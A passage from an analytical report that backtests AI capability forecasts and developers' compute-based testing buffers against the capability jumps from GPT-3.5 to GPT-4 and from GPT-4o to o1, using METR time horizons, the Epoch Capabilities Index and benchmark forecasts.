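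Index scores can also bring later data into a backtest, because Epoch AI refits the ECI as new results arrive. Deleting every model released after 2024 from today's index doesn't remove those models' influence on the older scores. For example, Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models do well yet, and later results may correct this. Rebuilding the index at each as-of date from the benchmark results that existed then keeps later results out of the scores.

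Financial backtests have the same problem when companies revise their past earnings. Enron, the American energy company, drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer report the original figures. A trading strategy backtested on the revised earnings would use information that investors didn't have in 2000.

Finally, a researcher can choose the shape of the curve after seeing the outcome. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits several shapes to models' time horizons and gets by far the lowest error from an S-shaped curve, which implies that progress will level off. But it measures the error on the same models it used to fit the curves. It also acknowledges that its comparison with METR's exponential curve is not rigorous, because its own curve has more parameters. A more flexible curve will usually fit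 old data better, whether or not it predicts the next model better. A backtest should either fix the shape beforehand or choose it again at each as-of date, using the shape that had best predicted the releases up to then.

### METR's revised time horizons

Even scores for a single test can change after publication. In January 2026 METR released a new version of its time horizon estimates. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228 and more than doubling the number of tasks that take an expert eight hours or longer. It had also switched to different testing software. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

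Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. The new figures mostly lie within the old error bars, but estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for recent ones, which made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

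The table converts METR's doubling times into the growth that a developer would expect over six months.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, old version | Doubling time, new version | Six months' growth, old version | Six months' growth, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 0.93 doublings | 0.93 doublings |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.10 doublings | 1.40 doublings |
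| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.68 doublings | 2.06 doublings |

(For the longest trend, METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested.)

In December 2025, a developer using the trend since 2023 would have expected 1.10 doublings in the next six months. The same calculation with the new estimates gives 1.40, although no new model came out in between. The starting year matters even more. On the old data alone, expected growth ranges from 0.93 to 1.68 doublings depending on the starting year, so whoever runs the backtest should fix that year in advance too.

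Mixing old and new figures can produce a miss that neither version contains. OpenAI released GPT-5 113 days after o3. In the old version, o3's horizon is 94 minutes, so the jump is 0.55 doublings, and the trend since 2023 predicts 0.68. In the new version, o3's horizon is 121 minutes, the jump is 0.82 and the trend predicts 0.86. An allowance equal to trend growth is large enough both times. But if the allowance comes from the old version and the jump from the new one, 0.82 exceeds 0.68 and the backtest records a miss. (Both trends include GPT-5 and later models, so this illustrates the effect of a revision and is not a proper backtest.)

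A jump in doublings depends only on the ratio of two horizons, so jumps would have stayed the same size if METR's revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked this with seven models scored on both versions. The slope between the two sets of scores, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.206, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 on the new one. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the stretch is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent distortion would take about 31 models.

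It is therefore safest to measure the jump on the same version of the test as the allowance. If the next model has a score only on the new version, the tester has to convert the allowance to that version first and include the conversion's uncertainty in the result.

Small changes to a test have the same effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82 percent of Cybench hacking tasks on an average single attempt, based on 39 of the set's 40 tasks. When it introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used only 37 tasks and reported 79 percent for the older model and 93 percent for the new one. The gain is 14 points if both scores come from the later report, but 11 if the Opus 4.5 score comes from the earlier one.

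### A backtested forecast and what happened next

The surest way to avoid hindsight is to publish a forecast and wait for the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but accept backtesting as a substitute because waiting can take months or years. Neither check is routine in AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that current methods lack the validation needed to judge their reliability, and that nobody has independently stress-tested the most influential models.

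Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) are an exception. They backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores, then used one to publish forecasts for January 2026, which readers can check against later results.

All six methods start from either a model's release date or the compute used to train it. Two predict the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then use an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. The measure is either PC-1, the single dimension that best summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model's Elo rating rises more when it beats a stronger opponent.

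The backtest used 38 openly available models and six benchmarks on subjects such as maths, science and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for frontier models, since forecasts of dangerous abilities need to be accurate for those models.

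This table shows each method's root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.082 means about 8 percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 worked best, but Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, from release date through Elo, because almost every frontier model has a public Elo rating. Many models lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1, and most developers no longer disclose training compute.

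The design avoids the worst kind of hindsight, since no fit includes models from the group it predicts. When Pimpale and colleagues tested PC-1 separately as a predictor, they also recalculated PC-1 at each step from earlier data and left out the benchmark they were predicting. Some hindsight remains. The models go back to 2023, but MMLU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, came out only in 2024, so nobody could have made the earliest predictions at the time. Each model also has only one Elo rating in the data, which reflects later votes and opponents.

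A bigger limitation is that the backtest covers little. Few of the 38 models were at the frontier when they came out, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence of how well the method works over longer periods, yet they went on to forecast almost a year ahead. They also backtested on question-and-answer tests of open models, but forecast how well leading models would perform as agents on computer tasks that take many steps.

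For those forecasts, they ran 17 models on Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and used METR's scores on RE-Bench, the machine-learning research tasks. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast assumes their own simple agent software, and the high one also draws on the best published results. The gap can be large. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their simple agent solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system solved 62 percent.

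Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the outcomes and the median forecasts from a survey on the same benchmarks. The survey had 421 respondents, many of them early in their AI careers.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
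| Cybench | 35% | 66% (55% with low elicitation) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 87% (54% with low elicitation) | 88% | 81% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 (low elicitation only) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The fair comparison for Cybench is the high-elicitation forecast, which was 16 points too low. Used as an allowance, it would have allowed for 31 points of growth, from 35 to 66 percent, but the actual score rose 47 points, to 82 percent. The forecast also falls short in log-odds, with a predicted gain of 1.28 against an actual gain of 2.14. Anthropic's run was missing one task, but counting it as a failure would lower the final score only from 82 to 80 percent.

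That allowance leaves out the scatter term. If a developer had used the typical error from the backtest, 0.095, as its scatter and set z at 1.64, it would have added 15.6 points and reached 81.6 percent. The actual score was 82 percent, so the allowance would have been only slightly too small. The match is partly luck, because the error comes from other benchmarks and much shorter periods. Still, it shows how large the scatter term may need to be. The trend covered about two thirds of the gain, and the scatter term would have covered nearly all of the rest.

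The forecast for when models would reach 90 percent on Cybench did worse. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent in February 2026, ten months before the best guess and two months before the interval began. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated. It had left out three tasks, so the score on all 40 could in principle have been as low as 86 percent.

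For RE-Bench, the best guess for matching the human experts' score of 1 was also December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that mark by the end of 2025, on five of the seven tasks. This result fell within the interval, but a range of nearly eight years would not help a developer decide when to have its safeguards ready.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned about one likely cause of such errors. Nearly all their data came from models that improved mainly through more pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and they did not model the gains from reasoning models. Some of the team thought the estimates were too conservative for this reason, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where three of them worked.

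That can't be the whole explanation, because the same method's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high. The survey respondents also guessed too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified, even though they could take reasoning models into account. Epoch AI read their comments and found that many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, and that some had not extrapolated the existing trend. Neither reason can explain the error of a fitted curve. Hacking ability may have grown unusually fast in 2025, which would plausibly help explain why both Cybench forecasts were too low, but one benchmark cannot establish that.

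### Retrodicting the years that built the model

By comparison, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) presents a forecast that passed its historical check perfectly. It estimates how many AI models will exceed the compute thresholds in regulation, such as the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The forecast projects the total compute that developers will use for training, assumes what share the largest model will take, and distributes the rest among smaller models. Running this a thousand times with varying assumptions gives a range for each year.

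Kumar and Manning tested their method by running the model on the years 2020 to 2023 and comparing its output with what had happened. They checked 24 counts, half of them for fixed thresholds and half for models within a certain distance of the largest. All 24 fell inside the 90 percent intervals. In 2023, for example, 54 models exceeded 10²³ operations, and the interval ran from 36 to 128. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence that their intervals will capture future counts.

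Kumar and Manning's backtest is much weaker evidence than it looks, because they built their model on data from 2017 to 2023. For example, they saw that the largest model's share of each year's training compute had mostly been between 10 and 50 percent, set aside a 78 percent share in 2018 as an outlier, and had their model draw values from 5 to 50 percent. GPT-3's 46 percent share in 2020 was one of the observations behind that range, which their model then used to produce its estimate for 2020.

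All 24 counts fell inside the model's 90 percent intervals, but well-sized intervals should miss about one count in ten, or two or three of the 24. If the counts were independent, all 24 would fall inside only about 8 percent of the time. They are far from independent, since every AI model above 10²⁵ operations is also above 10²⁴, so this doesn't prove that the intervals are too wide. Four of the counts were also trivial, because the forecasting model predicted zero with no uncertainty and the answer was zero. The exercise shows that the forecasting model can reproduce the past. Failing that check would have been a serious problem, but passing it gives little idea of how well the model predicts years outside the data used to fit it.

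Kumar and Manning's result for 2024 comes closer to a real test, because they left that year out of the fit. Their median projection was 23 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of the year, with an interval from 18 to 27, and Epoch AI's database listed 24. However, they still used data from 2024, because they set the size of the year's largest model to the actual figure for GPT-4o.

A walk-forward version would set every range from the data for 2017 to 2019, predict 2020, add that year's data and continue. The outlier from 2018 would then be one of only three observations of the largest model's share, and much harder to exclude. The same mistake is possible when testing growth allowances. If a developer estimates the scatter from a period that includes GPT-4 and o1, then checks whether the allowance would have covered them, those two jumps have already helped make the allowance larger.

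## The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, no AI developer had published a growth allowance. Anthropic published its first policy six months later and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, so a backtest of this step has to apply rules that developers wrote later, with some hindsight. Anthropic had already seen GPT-4 when it chose its 4x interval and 6x buffer, so covering this step would be weaker evidence that they are adequate than if Anthropic had chosen them in 2022.

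The starting point is also ambiguous, because OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for several models. The first came out in March 2022, and the best known, the one behind ChatGPT, came out that November. The calculations below that depend on time start from March 2022, which leaves a full year for growth. Starting from November would leave three and a half months and make the expected growth much smaller.

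### Training compute against a 6x buffer

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's database of large training runs, *Compute-intensive models*, adds the figure for GPT-3.5.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 160x |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8.3x |
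| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.1x |

OpenAI published the training compute figure for GPT-3, but Epoch AI's database labels the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "speculative". Epoch AI's 90 percent range for GPT-4 is 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the GPT-3.5 figure is exactly right, that range implies that training compute grew by 3.2x to 17x from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

For a developer that tests only finished models, the central estimate of 8.1x exceeds a 6x buffer by a factor of about 1.4. If the error in GPT-4's estimate is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 70 percent chance that the true multiple was above 6. The chance is slightly lower if the GPT-3.5 figure is just as uncertain.

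However, Anthropic's rule counts effective compute, which also includes improvements in training methods. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, methods 1.9 times as efficient would have brought the step to 6x. At the illustrative pace in Anthropic's current policy, where algorithms become 3x better in a year, the central estimate rises from 8.1x to 24x. So a 6x buffer was very probably too small to cover this step.

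A step larger than 6x was also foreseeable. OpenAI's two previous steps had both exceeded 6x, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that the company historically scaled up by around 100x with each whole-number generation.

Testing during training changes the result. Suppose the developer tests GPT-3.5 and finds it just under the alarm, so that the threshold is at 6 times GPT-3.5's compute. Under the 4x rule, the next test is due when the new run reaches 4 times GPT-3.5's compute, about halfway through. The developer tests the finished model when the run ends at 8.1x. The 6x buffer therefore has to cover growth of 4x and then 2x, and it is larger than both. If GPT-4 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the steps would be 4x, 4x and 1.1x. Compute never grows more than 4x between tests, so the buffer is large enough anywhere in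 Epoch AI's range.

The remaining problem is the time that testing takes. In this worst case, the halfway test triggers the alarm, and the developer has until 6x to act. Epoch AI's database lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for GPT-4. For an Amazon model trained on the same type of chip, the database assumes that the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed. If GPT-4's chips did too, the whole run took about 104 days, and going from 4x to 6x took about 25 of them. A month of testing would have ended several days too late unless OpenAI had paused the run. If GPT-4's methods were also three times as efficient as GPT-3.5's, the time from 4x to 6x shrinks to eight or nine days.

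The 4x rule therefore covers the step to GPT-4 only for a developer that pauses training or tests quickly. Google DeepMind's 2024 rule, with a test every 6x and a 6x buffer, would have put the mid-training test at the point where the buffer ran out.

### Task length, from three earlier models

METR's time horizon measures capability more directly than compute, which is an input to development. METR later tested models as old as GPT-2, so anyone can now fit the trend before GPT-4. The course page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces METR's release dates and original scores.

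| Model | Release date used by METR | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36.3 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |

A straight line through the logarithms of the first three horizons gives a doubling time of 289 days. (METR's fit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave 207 days, but it included GPT-4 and later models.) Over the 364 days to GPT-4's release, the line predicts 1.26 doublings. The horizon actually grew by 3.15 doublings, or about ninefold.

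The allowance also has a scatter term. The gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was 0.27 doublings larger than the line predicts, and the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was 0.24 doublings smaller. The standard deviation of these two differences is 0.36 doublings. With z = 1.64, the full allowance is 1.85 doublings.

| Scores and dates | Trend growth | Allowance | GPT-4's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, METR's dates | 1.26 | 1.85 | 3.15 | Miss, shortfall 1.30 |
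| Revised score for GPT-4, METR's dates | 1.26 | 1.85 | 2.53 | Miss, shortfall 0.68 |
| Original scores, GPT-2 dated to November 2019 | 1.53 | 3.56 | 3.15 | Covered |

The second row uses METR's estimate from January 2026, which lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR did not retest the three older models, partly because they would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The smaller gain compares a new score for GPT-4 with an old one for GPT-3.5. If a retest had also lowered GPT-3.5's horizon by 35 percent, the gain would return to 3.15 doublings. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the 3.5-minute estimate may not be final.

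The third row changes only the date of GPT-2. METR uses the month in which OpenAI first announced the model, while Epoch AI's table dates its largest version nine months later, to November 2019. The later date makes the trend somewhat steeper, but it mainly increases the scatter. The first gain is now much faster than the trend and the second much slower, so the standard deviation rises from 0.36 to 1.24. This nearly doubles the allowance, which covers GPT-4 only because the line fits the earlier models badly.

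Two gains are also too few for the usual multiplier of 1.64, which assumes that the developer knows the true scatter. Student's t distribution, the standard correction for small samples, raises the multiplier to 6.3. With METR's dates, the allowance then becomes 3.5 doublings, which covers GPT-4. But 3.5 doublings is more than an elevenfold increase in task length, so a developer with a threshold at eight hours would have to set its alarm at tasks of about 40 minutes.

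The scores have problems too. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested later models that OpenAI advertises as equivalent and plotted them at the originals' dates. The substitute for GPT-3.5 came out six months after GPT-4. If it was better than the original, the real jump was larger than the one METR measured. The jump also spans two sets of tasks. METR wrote a set lasting 1 to 30 seconds to measure models from before 2023, and its other tasks take a minute or more. METR's curves show a break in success rates between the two sets, and GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls between their task lengths.

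Despite these problems, trend growth alone is at most half of GPT-4's gain in all three rows. Whether the full allowance would have been large enough depends on the scatter in gains, which two gains are too few to estimate precisely.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The public ECI series starts in February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4's release, so it can measure the jump but has no earlier trend to compare it with. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 113 and GPT-4 at 126, a jump of about 13 points. This estimate varies with the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the source. The same data put the November 2023 version at 118, for a jump of 8 points, while Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)* puts the June version at 106 and GPT-4 at 122, a jump of 16. Both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo came out after GPT-4.

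To study whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 by accepting models with fewer benchmark scores. In this version, the original GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier grew by 8 points a year until April 2024, so by this measure GPT-4's gain of about 7 points was not a jump.

But the trend of 8 points a year includes GPT-4 and the year after it. On the as-of date, the extended series had only four frontier models: Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5. All four came out within about three months, from December 2021 to March 2022. A line fitted to them rises by 45 points a year, and no developer could have based a sensible allowance on that slope. The scores are also very uncertain, ranging from 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and from 115 to 133 for GPT-4.

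GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A developer that enlarged its allowance in response to GPT-4 would have set it far too high for the next twelve months.

### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

Some people did publish forecasts before GPT-4. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted what the best scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, would be a year later. MATH contains high-school maths competition problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports the results.

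| Benchmark | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

On MATH, the forecasters allowed for 6 points of growth, and the score rose by 43. They considered any score above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but even an allowance reaching that score would have been 30 points too small. On MMLU, they predicted a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 24, a result they had rated as very unlikely. Measured in log-odds, the actual gain was still nearly four times the predicted one on MATH and nearly twice on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than the forecasters'.

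The MATH result also shows that compute-based testing can miss gains from specialised training. The 50 percent came from Minerva, which Google made by training its earlier PaLM model further on mathematical and scientific text. According to Epoch AI's database, this added only 8.5 percent to PaLM's compute, so a rule requiring a test after every 4x increase would not have required one here. Anthropic's rule of testing every three months might have led to a test of Minerva, but its 6x buffer does not indicate how much specialised training can add.

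These forecasts ended nine months before GPT-4. In mid-2022 Steinhardt published new forecasts for July 2023, which covered GPT-4's release and were more accurate. The result was at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. An allowance set at the 95th percentile of his forecasts would have covered both. It probably helped that he had just seen how wrong the 2021 forecasts were.

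Others adjusted less. Steinhardt thought that machine-learning researchers did reasonably well on the two benchmarks in a late-2022 forecasting tournament, but the professional forecasters in the same tournament still guessed too low. A good forecast for a benchmark also did not mean a good forecast for the tasks people cared about. In a mid-2022 survey, researchers expected AI to take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

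### What OpenAI predicted from smaller models

OpenAI had better information than any outside forecaster, because it could train small models with GPT-4's methods and extrapolate from them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents two such extrapolations. One accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss (its error in predicting the next word) on a collection of OpenAI's own code, using a power law fitted only to smaller models.

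The other concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Before training finished, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve them. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report plots the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was again very accurate.

OpenAI made this forecast in advance, so it is a far stronger test than refitting old data. It does not extend to dangerous abilities, though, and the omitted problems show why. To extrapolate a success rate, OpenAI needed several smaller models that solved a problem often enough to measure. Dangerous tasks tend to be ones that smaller models almost never solve, since a developer worries most about things its current models cannot yet do.

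Forecasts also depend on how close the smaller models are to the target in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted similar curves to success rates on one benchmark, using only models below a certain amount of compute, and then predicted a larger model's success rate. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. GPT-3.5 was well within that range of GPT-4, so the compute gap alone would not have prevented a useful forecast on tests where GPT-3.5 sometimes succeeded.

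Scores on multiple-choice tests, the format of most early tests of hazardous knowledge, are hard to predict for another reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. Loss depends on the probability of the correct text, while the test score also depends on how the wrong options compare. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 30 percent and the three wrong ones 25, 10 and 5 percent, with the rest going to text that is not an option. If a larger model raises the right answer to 35 percent but one wrong answer to 40, it gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the correct text.

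GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was sensible when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on the task as they grew larger, so a developer extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline.

There was also no standard public test of hazardous knowledge to make a prediction on, because WMDP appeared a year after GPT-4. Ordinary benchmarks give an indirect idea of how much such knowledge may have grown, since Ren and colleagues found that WMDP scores correlate closely with general ability. On MMLU, Epoch AI lists scores of 69 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 86 percent for GPT-4. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths word problems, the scores are 58 and 92 percent.

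In log-odds, the gain is 1.0 on MMLU and 2.1 on GSM8K. WMDP is more like MMLU because both are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Planning an attack or fixing a failed experiment is more like GSM8K because it takes several steps that depend on each other. If those abilities grew at a rate similar to GSM8K performance, an allowance just large enough for the gain in knowledge would have been about half the size needed to cover them.

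## The step from GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, that September and the full version, o1, in December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published testing rules by then, so a backtest of this step can use those rules. The ECI covers more than a year of frontier models before o1-preview, which is enough to calculate a trend. The index dates from late 2025, so the calculation shows what a developer with an equivalent index would have concluded in June 2024.

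### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI treats GPT-4 as the first true frontier model in the index. Four more models had set a new record by June 2024.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
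| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | none (fixed by definition) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |

The frontier rose 3.8 points in the 464 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.0 points a year. An allowance for six months of growth at that rate is 1.5 points. o1-preview came out four months after GPT-4o and scored 7.0 points higher. o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o and scored 13.9 points higher, more than four years of growth at the earlier rate.

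This trend slightly favours the allowance, because it includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out five weeks after GPT-4o. Ending the trend at GPT-4o gives 2.2 points a year, and a least-squares line through all five models gives 2.3.

The scatter term raises the allowance, but not enough to cover the step from GPT-4o to o1. Claude 3 Opus gained 2.6 points less than the trend predicted for the year since GPT-4, and each of the next three models gained 0.8 or 0.9 points more than predicted. The standard deviation of these four differences is 1.7 points, so with z = 1.64 the scatter term adds 2.8 points to the allowance. Correcting for the small sample with Student's t distribution raises the multiplier to 2.35 and the scatter term to 4.0 points.

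| Six-month allowance | Size | Shortfall for o1-preview | Shortfall for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend growth only | 1.5 | 5.5 | 12.4 |
| With scatter, z = 1.64 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| With scatter, small-sample multiplier | 5.5 | 1.4 | 8.3 |

Using the actual gaps of four and seven months would change each allowance by half a point at most.

Uncertainty in the scores could change the result for o1-preview. If the errors for GPT-4o and o1-preview are independent, the 90 percent range for the jump is about 3 to 13 points. Trend growth alone is too small anywhere in that range, but the two larger allowances might have been enough. For o1, the range is about 11 to 19 points, and all three allowances are too small throughout.

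Using a longer record also makes it less clear whether o1-preview exceeded the allowance. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* uses data back to December 2021 and estimates growth before April 2024 at about 8 points a year. Six months at that rate is 4 points, and adding a scatter term of 2.8 would bring the allowance to 6.8. That is almost exactly the size of the jump to o1-preview but only half of the jump to o1. However, Epoch AI warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

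On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.28. Their trend from before April 2024 predicts a gain of 0.21 over the seven months between the two releases, but the actual gain was 0.51. They also found that a straight line fitted to the frontier's scores as of the start of September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Both results can hold because much of a year's growth can arrive in one release. An allowance has to cover that release even when the forecast for the whole year is nearly right.

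### What hindsight would change

Epoch AI now gives a slope of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Using it would double the trend-only allowance to 3 points, but five of the ten models used to estimate that slope came out after o1-preview, the last being GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Hindsight makes an even bigger difference to the range around the trend. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the next non-reasoning model in mid-September 2024 is 127 to 138. o1-preview falls inside it, so a backtest using this range would classify the jump as ordinary scatter. The full o1 is above even this range, which has an upper end of 139 by mid-December.

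A developer that tested both o1-preview and o1 had to cover two jumps of about 7 points instead of one of 14. For the second jump, it could have updated its trend with the September releases. The highest-scoring of these was o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model released the same day as o1-preview, which scores 136.6. Including it raises the growth rate to 7.0 points a year and the scatter to 4.1 points. Over the three months to o1, the allowance would then have been 1.8 points for growth plus 6.7 for scatter. The total of 8.5 points is enough to cover the 6.9-point jump from o1-preview. Most of the allowance comes from scatter, so the result does not depend on whether reasoning models had started a faster trend.

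### Why training compute hardly registered the jump

Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built on. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the step was at most about 1.2x in raw compute. That is far below the 4x threshold for a new test in Anthropic's rules, and below OpenAI's 2x threshold. On a logarithmic scale, it is about a tenth of a 6x buffer.

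The gain came from reinforcement learning and from more time to think before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 improved steadily as each increased. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily improve text prediction, so prediction loss could have failed to reflect most of its effect.

Longer thinking is even harder to capture, because it happens after training. On AIME, a contest for strong high-school maths students, GPT-4o solved 9 percent of problems in a single attempt and o1 solved 74 percent. o1 reached 83 percent with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. All three o1 results came from the same weights, so no measure of training compute could distinguish them.

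Anthropic's three-month rule would have helped more. If OpenAI had followed it, a test would have been due in mid-August 2024, about a month before o1-preview's release, but OpenAI still wouldn't have known from the rule how large a gain to expect.

### A broader definition of effective compute

A defender of compute-based allowances could reply that prediction loss was the wrong measure, and that effective compute should count any improvement in what a model can do. Epoch AI has used both definitions. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares training methods by the compute they need to reach the same prediction loss, while *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares them by the compute they need to reach the same capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking loss, but it supports the broader definition to some extent, because a footnote defines scaling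 as broadly increasing a system's capabilities, through either more compute or better algorithms.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* makes it possible to test this reply. It fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of their pre-training compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divides it by GPT-4o's compute. The result is about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Early reasoning models also gained on the order of 10x on two sets of maths problems.

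This broader definition counts the step from GPT-4o to o1 as growth in effective compute, while the narrower one does not capture it. The step exceeds a 6x buffer by a factor of about 1.5, at least for a developer that tests only finished models. At the illustrative pace in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute would have grown only about 3.7x in the seven months between the two models.

Testing every 4x would in principle make the buffer large enough, as it did for GPT-4, by splitting the 9x increase into steps of 4x and 2.25x. However, while a developer can calculate before a pre-training run when compute will reach 4x, it can measure growth in effective compute during reinforcement learning only by running benchmarks. It would therefore need to run automated tests throughout.

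Even that might not trigger a full assessment in time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimates that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the same was true of o1, each contributed about 3x, and training alone would not have reached the 4x mark. The developer would also have to run its tests with as much thinking time as users could buy.

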